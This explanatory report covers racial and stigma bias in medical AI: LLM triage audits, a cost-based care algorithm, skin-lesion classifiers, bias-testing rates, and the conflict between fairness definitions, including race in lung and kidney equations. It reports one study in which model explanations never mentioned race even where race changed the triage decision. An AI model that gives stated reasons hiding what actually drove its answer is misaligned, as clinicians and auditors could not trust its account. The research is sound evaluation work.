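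In all 20 combinations of model and layout, the teams gave the Black version of the patient slightly more urgent care on average. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving 2 to 7 of every 100 Black patients up one level. The researchers ran each combination three times. Black patients received more urgent care on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and the gap was zero in the other three.

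Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable by itself. To see the difference, someone would have to compare the two versions of the patient, which no member of the team can do. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their answers, none of the 1,983 explanations from cases where the decisions differed mentioned race, so reading a model's stated reasons is a poor way to look for this kind of bias.

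They also argue that every model has at least one layout that amplifies the gap, but their evidence for this is weaker. The gap grew during discussion in 12 of the 20 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. The average gap across all 20 was 0.044 both before and after discussion. The copies gave their first answers before communicating, so the layout could not have affected those answers, but Mistral's initial gap still ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four layouts. That spread is run-to-run noise, and it is larger than any change that discussion produced.

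Noise less convincingly explains the overall tilt toward Black patients. When the models answered alone, switching the patient's race changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, well within the range of the noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues found. But with Llama, the Black version received the more urgent level in 99 of 110 changes, whereas noise would have split them about evenly. However, each case contributed up to 12 readings, so as few as 10 unusual cases could have produced all 110 changes. Wang and colleagues present their figures as descriptive estimates, without significance tests.

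Telling the final step to be fair, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because race had already influenced the triage levels and test orders that the copies passed along. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case at the start necessarily eliminated the gap, with little effect on accuracy, but this may not work as well with real medical notes, which can reveal a patient's race indirectly. The researchers prefer to show each copy a different racial version of the patient, so that the team makes the missing comparison itself. This cut the gap within the team by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others.

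Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent care for Black patients can be harmful, even if it seems to correct for past neglect, because unnecessary urgency takes up emergency staff's time and exposes patients to tests they do not need. They also found no sign that the extra urgency made care more appropriate for either group.

### Stigma in emergency records

The two audits above can show that a model's answer changes, but they are less suited to showing which patients are harmed. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center addressed this in a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They paired patients who had seemed equally sick on arrival, but in each pair, only one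 later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source models which patient to treat first. The models chose the right patient much more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added a detail to the record and checked whether the model switched to the wrong patient.

Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the team made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. Young and Matthews, in their summary of the study, add homelessness, age and substance use to the details that caused harm.

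Stigmatizing phrases also produced more harmful switches than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some paired phrases differed in substance as well as tone, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of stigma from the effect of new medical information. One pair contrasted a patient "on maintenance therapy" for opioid addiction with one who had injected heroin that day, and a doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently.

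These results could still matter for racial equity. If doctors describe Black patients as frequent or difficult visitors more often than white patients, a model whose answers change with those labels will put Black patients at a disadvantage, even if its answers don't change with race itself. An audit that changes only the word "Black" to "white" would not detect this.

### How these results can all be true

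The three audits conflict less than they appear to. Young and Matthews found a slight difference in the same direction as Wang and colleagues did. When the prompt stated race, Black patients received higher average pain ratings than white patients in 15 of 17 configurations, although the median gap was only 0.03 points. The two studies differ mainly in their standard of evidence. Young and Matthews tested whether any single difference remained statistically significant after correction, while Wang and colleagues tested whether many small differences pointed the same way. Wang and colleagues' test could therefore detect a tiny bias shared by many models that Young and Matthews' test would miss.

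Unlike the other studies, the triage study by Jarrett and colleagues looked for details that pushed a deteriorating patient down the queue. If the word "Black" makes a model treat a patient as slightly more urgent, adding it to the sicker patient's record would not push that patient down. Their result on race is therefore compatible with the tilt that Wang and colleagues found.

Other tests have found more bias. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined combinations of race and sex in emergency triage and, according to Young and Matthews, found gaps between these groups. Young and Matthews also cite two reviews, covering 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias as pervasive across medical uses of AI. Some of that research used older models, and the tasks varied widely. Young and Matthews think newer training methods have removed the most direct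 form of racial bias, at least when a case is short and the model can give only a brief answer. Real records are longer and contain many more clues to a patient's identity, such as dialect, address and insurance, which Young and Matthews did not test.

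## What bias has been found in other clinical tools, and when is a tool fair?

Hospitals used predictive algorithms long before chatbots, and researchers have found serious racial bias in some of these algorithms. One cause is that a tool predicts something other than what patients need. Another is unrepresentative training data. Even when the cause is clear, people can disagree about what would make the tool fair, because reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Much of the dispute over removing race from medical equations comes from this conflict.

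### A tool that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. These programs are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients.

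The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

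This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. When people have trouble getting care, less is spent on their illnesses, so even an accurate prediction of spending will understate their needs. This algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit of only its cost predictions would have missed the bias.

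Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from predictions based only on cost reduced the bias by 84%.

The data are more than a decade old and come from one hospital, so they do not show how biased today's tools are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits this case and argues that adding more patient data can make a tool worse when its target is biased, because the tool may get better at predicting the wrong thing. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible targets before building a tool. In the health-cost example, the method identified the least biased target using 1,024 patients,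 3% of the available data. The developers of the comorbidity index that RAISE Health is funding must also choose a target.

### Tools that learned from too few kinds of patients

In 2022, Stanford researchers including Roxana Daneshjou, later an author of the chatbot study, reported a different problem in algorithms that judge whether a skin lesion is cancerous. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, they collected 656 images of lesions from Stanford patients, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and divided them by skin tone into three groups of similar size. They then tested three existing algorithms on the images.

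They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an algorithm rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Algorithm | AUC, lightest skin | AUC, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

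DeepDerm did no better than guessing on the darkest skin. None of the algorithms did well on light skin either, partly because the images included uncommon diseases. When the team trained algorithms further on the new images, the gap between light and dark skin closed. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, which is a problem for developers who use dermatologists' judgments as the correct answers in training.

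In *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (2020), another Stanford team, Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz, examined where training patients lived in studies published from 2015 to 2019. Of the 56 studies that used patients from identifiable US locations, 40 (71%) used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. The team did not test whether the tools failed in those states, but diseases, incomes and medical practice vary from place to place, so good results in Boston are weak evidence that a tool will work in rural Mississippi. Both Stanford studies predate RAISE Health, although Langlotz now leads one of its grants.

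*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, still found a skin-tone gap, averaging 0.07 AUC. That is smaller than the gaps in the table, but the tools and images differ, so this does not show that the gap is narrowing. The tools performed best in specialist clinics and worst with smartphone images, which people without access to a dermatologist are the most likely to rely on. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2025 review, describes a test on 324 biopsy-confirmed images in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, was also less accurate for melanoma on darker skin. GPT-4o is several generations old, so newer models may do better.

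Better data have been slow to arrive. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* warns that the Stanford image set is too small to train models that work on all skin types. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, notes that the Fitzpatrick scale, the usual measure of skin tone, was not designed for that purpose. The same review describes chest X-ray models that miss disease more often in some groups, with larger disparities among Black women. Such models can also infer demographic information they were not given.

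### How often researchers look for bias

At the 2025 RAISE Health symposium, Sanmi Koyejo remarked on the lack of bias testing. In covering the remark, Armitage reported that only 5% of "health care AI studies" used real patient data and 16% assessed bias or fairness, but these figures match a review that covered only language models. The review sorted 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 and found that 95.4% measured accuracy, while 15.8% measured fairness, bias or toxicity. The reviewers worked mainly from titles and abstracts, with help from GPT-4, so they could have missed bias checks that appeared only in the full text.

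A more recent review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found that 1,048 of 4,609 studies, or 23%, used real patient data, compared with 5% in the earlier review. Only 19 of those studies were prospective randomized trials, the strongest test of whether a tool helps patients. Some of the increase may be progress, but the two reviews selected and classified studies differently.

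The counts of bias assessment are even harder to compare. *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found 278 studies that assessed bias and 757 that did not, a share of 27%. But the review's protocol, *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026), lists search terms such as "bias" and "fair," and such a search is likely to turn up more studies that assess bias than a neutral one would. The review reports much lower rates for individual specialties, at 11.7% in psychiatry, 9.8% in oncology and 6.5% in radiology.

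In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found that 38% of studies assessed "fairness and inclusiveness", but that category also covered whether answers were concise or comprehensive, so a study could be counted without testing for bias. It is unclear whether bias testing has become more common since Koyejo's figures, but in every count most studies still omit it.

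### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

Researchers who test a tool for bias have to decide what equal treatment means. One standard, equal predictive value, requires that when the tool flags a patient as sick, it is right equally often in every group. Another, equal error rates, requires that the tool miss the same share of sick patients and wrongly flag the same share of healthy ones in every group.

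Both sound like minimum requirements. But if a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool cannot meet both.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people in Group A, where 20% have a disease, and 1,000 people in Group B, where 10% have it. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity), and half of the people it flags have the disease (its predictive value).

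| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 200 | 100 |
| Sick people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| All healthy people | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

A positive result means the same thing in both groups, but a healthy person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. The formula shows why:

False-positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value]

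If sensitivity and predictive value are the same in both groups, only prevalence can differ, and the false-positive rate has to differ with it.

Any repair would make the tool worse in another way. If the tool flagged 20% of healthy people in Group B as well, it would raise 180 false alarms alongside the 80 correct ones, and its predictive value there would fall to 31%. If the developers instead cut Group A's false-positive rate to 8.9% and kept the predictive value at 50%, the tool would catch only 36% of Group A's sick people.

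Computer scientists proved general versions of this result, known as the impossibility theorem, in 2016 and 2017, after a dispute over software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) argue in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that medicine has largely overlooked the theorem. They checked seven major medical society documents on revising race-based algorithms, and none cited the seminal research on algorithmic fairness.

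The better standard depends on what the tool is for. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that no tool could satisfy every definition of fairness, so they asked whether the same score meant the same level of illness in Black and white patients. For a tool that gives scores, this is the equivalent of equal predictive value. That standard made sense because the score determined who got help. If a positive result led directly to a risky procedure, the false-positive rate would matter more.

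### Should medical equations include race?

By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. The main argument for removing it is that race is a poor proxy for biology, so adjusting for it can make damage from pollution or poverty look normal.

Mortality studies support this argument for lung function. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe research from 2012 showing that a given lung volume carried the same risk of death for Black and white patients, and later studies had similar results. The old race-specific equations failed the test of equal predictive value because Black and white patients with the same score had different risks of death. The race-averaged equations that replaced them pass this test.

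But using an average across races also means assuming something about why groups differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured this assumption using survey data from 9,878 US adults. For Black adults, the new equations set the expected value about 62% of the way from the old Black value to the old white value. For example, if the old equations predicted 3.5 liters for a Black patient and 4.0 for a white patient of the same age, sex and height, the new ones would predict about 3.8 for both. That value is right if 62% of the gap comes from harmful exposures.

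The 62% figure came from giving four racial groups equal weight in the average, not from evidence about exposures. In an earlier study, Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others attributed only 26.3% of the Black–white gap to social and environmental conditions. For Asian adults, the new equations imply a share of 39%, compared with an estimate of 6.6%. These comparisons suggest that the new equations overcorrect but don't prove it, because a survey can account only for the exposures it measures and may miss many from childhood.

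The new lung equations also help Black patients in some decisions and hurt them in others. Horsfall and colleagues collected these estimates:

| Decision | Estimated effect of the race-averaged equations |
|---|---|
| Lung transplants | Waits 4.3 days shorter for Black and Asian candidates, 1.1 days longer for white and Hispanic candidates |
| Compensation for impairment | Eligibility doubles among Black adults and falls by 25% among white adults |
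| Jobs such as firefighting | More Black adults and fewer white adults disqualified |
| Lung cancer surgery | Referrals of Black patients fall from 79% to 53% |

All four are predictions rather than observed results, and the surgery figures come from surgeons' responses to hypothetical cases. But the pattern makes sense, because a lower score helps someone who needs to prove illness and harms someone who needs to prove fitness. In 1978, US regulators required race adjustment in lung tests for cotton workers to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants. The old equations gave Black and white people similar scores on average, which is a reasonable standard for hiring. When the groups' health differs, those scores cannot also have equal predictive value for both groups, so no single equation will suit both a clinic and an employer.

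Greater accuracy does not prove that a tool is fair either. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately bad equation that set the same expected lung function for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, it predicted death within 10 years better than either real equation, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.64 for the race-averaged version and 0.60 for the race-specific one. A likely reason is that older people have weaker lungs and are also more likely to die, so a score that isn't adjusted for age reflects it. That also makes the equation useless for judging whether someone's lungs are healthy for their age.

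Two societies, in thoracic surgery and osteoporosis, have kept race in their risk calculators. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the societies concluded that removing it would reduce accuracy too much, and that the loss would fall unfairly on underserved patients. For example, fractures are less common among Black Americans than among white Americans, so a shared average would understate the risk for white patients and overstate it for Black patients, who might then take drugs they do not need. Opponents can reply that an equation that includes race may lead doctors to overlook Black patients at high risk. Whether to keep race therefore depends partly on whether undertreatment or overtreatment does more harm.

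Removing race from the kidney equations can introduce a new error. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) compared race-free estimates in 9,691 US adults. The estimate from creatinine alone was lower than the one that also used cystatin C, by an average of 11.9 points in Black adults and 6.2 points in others. Creatinine alone placed about a quarter of Black adults in a worse stage of kidney disease than the combined estimate did, compared with roughly one in seven others. Neither estimate is a direct measurement, but the ones that included cystatin C improved predictions of death, whereas creatinine alone did not. The creatinine-only version of the new equation may therefore underestimate Black patients' kidney function. Adding the cystatin C blood test reduces this problem without using race.

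Patients seem less opposed to using race than the medical societies are. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, 75% were comfortable with race as an input to medical calculators, but only 47% were comfortable with postal codes, a common substitute for race. For lung tests, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the averaged ones. In another survey, of 66 US lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% preferred the averaged ones. Public preference is not evidence of which equation is more accurate, but developers should not assume that patients will find a neighborhood score fairer than race.

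### Which standard does RAISE Health's definition select?

RAISE Health's definition of "equitable" does not specify any of these standards. The 2025 version calls for AI that benefits everyone in the community. The screening tool in the example above could benefit both groups whether it gave healthy people in Group A twice as many false alarms or its developers equalized the false alarms.

The 2024 version comes closer because it calls for high-quality care for under-represented groups and for tools that accurately reflect that care. This would count against the skin algorithms that did barely better than guessing on dark skin. But it sets a quality standard for these groups without a rule for comparing them with others, and "accurately" could refer to predictive value, error rates or both.

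Lloyd Minor said early on that AI should not worsen health inequalities, a standard that depends on what happens to patients after someone uses the tool. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fails that standard, however well it predicted costs. The lung equations are a harder case because they would probably narrow some inequalities and widen others.

It may be wise for RAISE Health not to impose one fairness formula on every tool, because the right choice depends so much on the decision the tool informs. But a reviewer would still need to know which error does the most harm in a particular use, and to whom. For a lung test, the answer could depend on whether the patient is seeking a diagnosis, an operation or a job.
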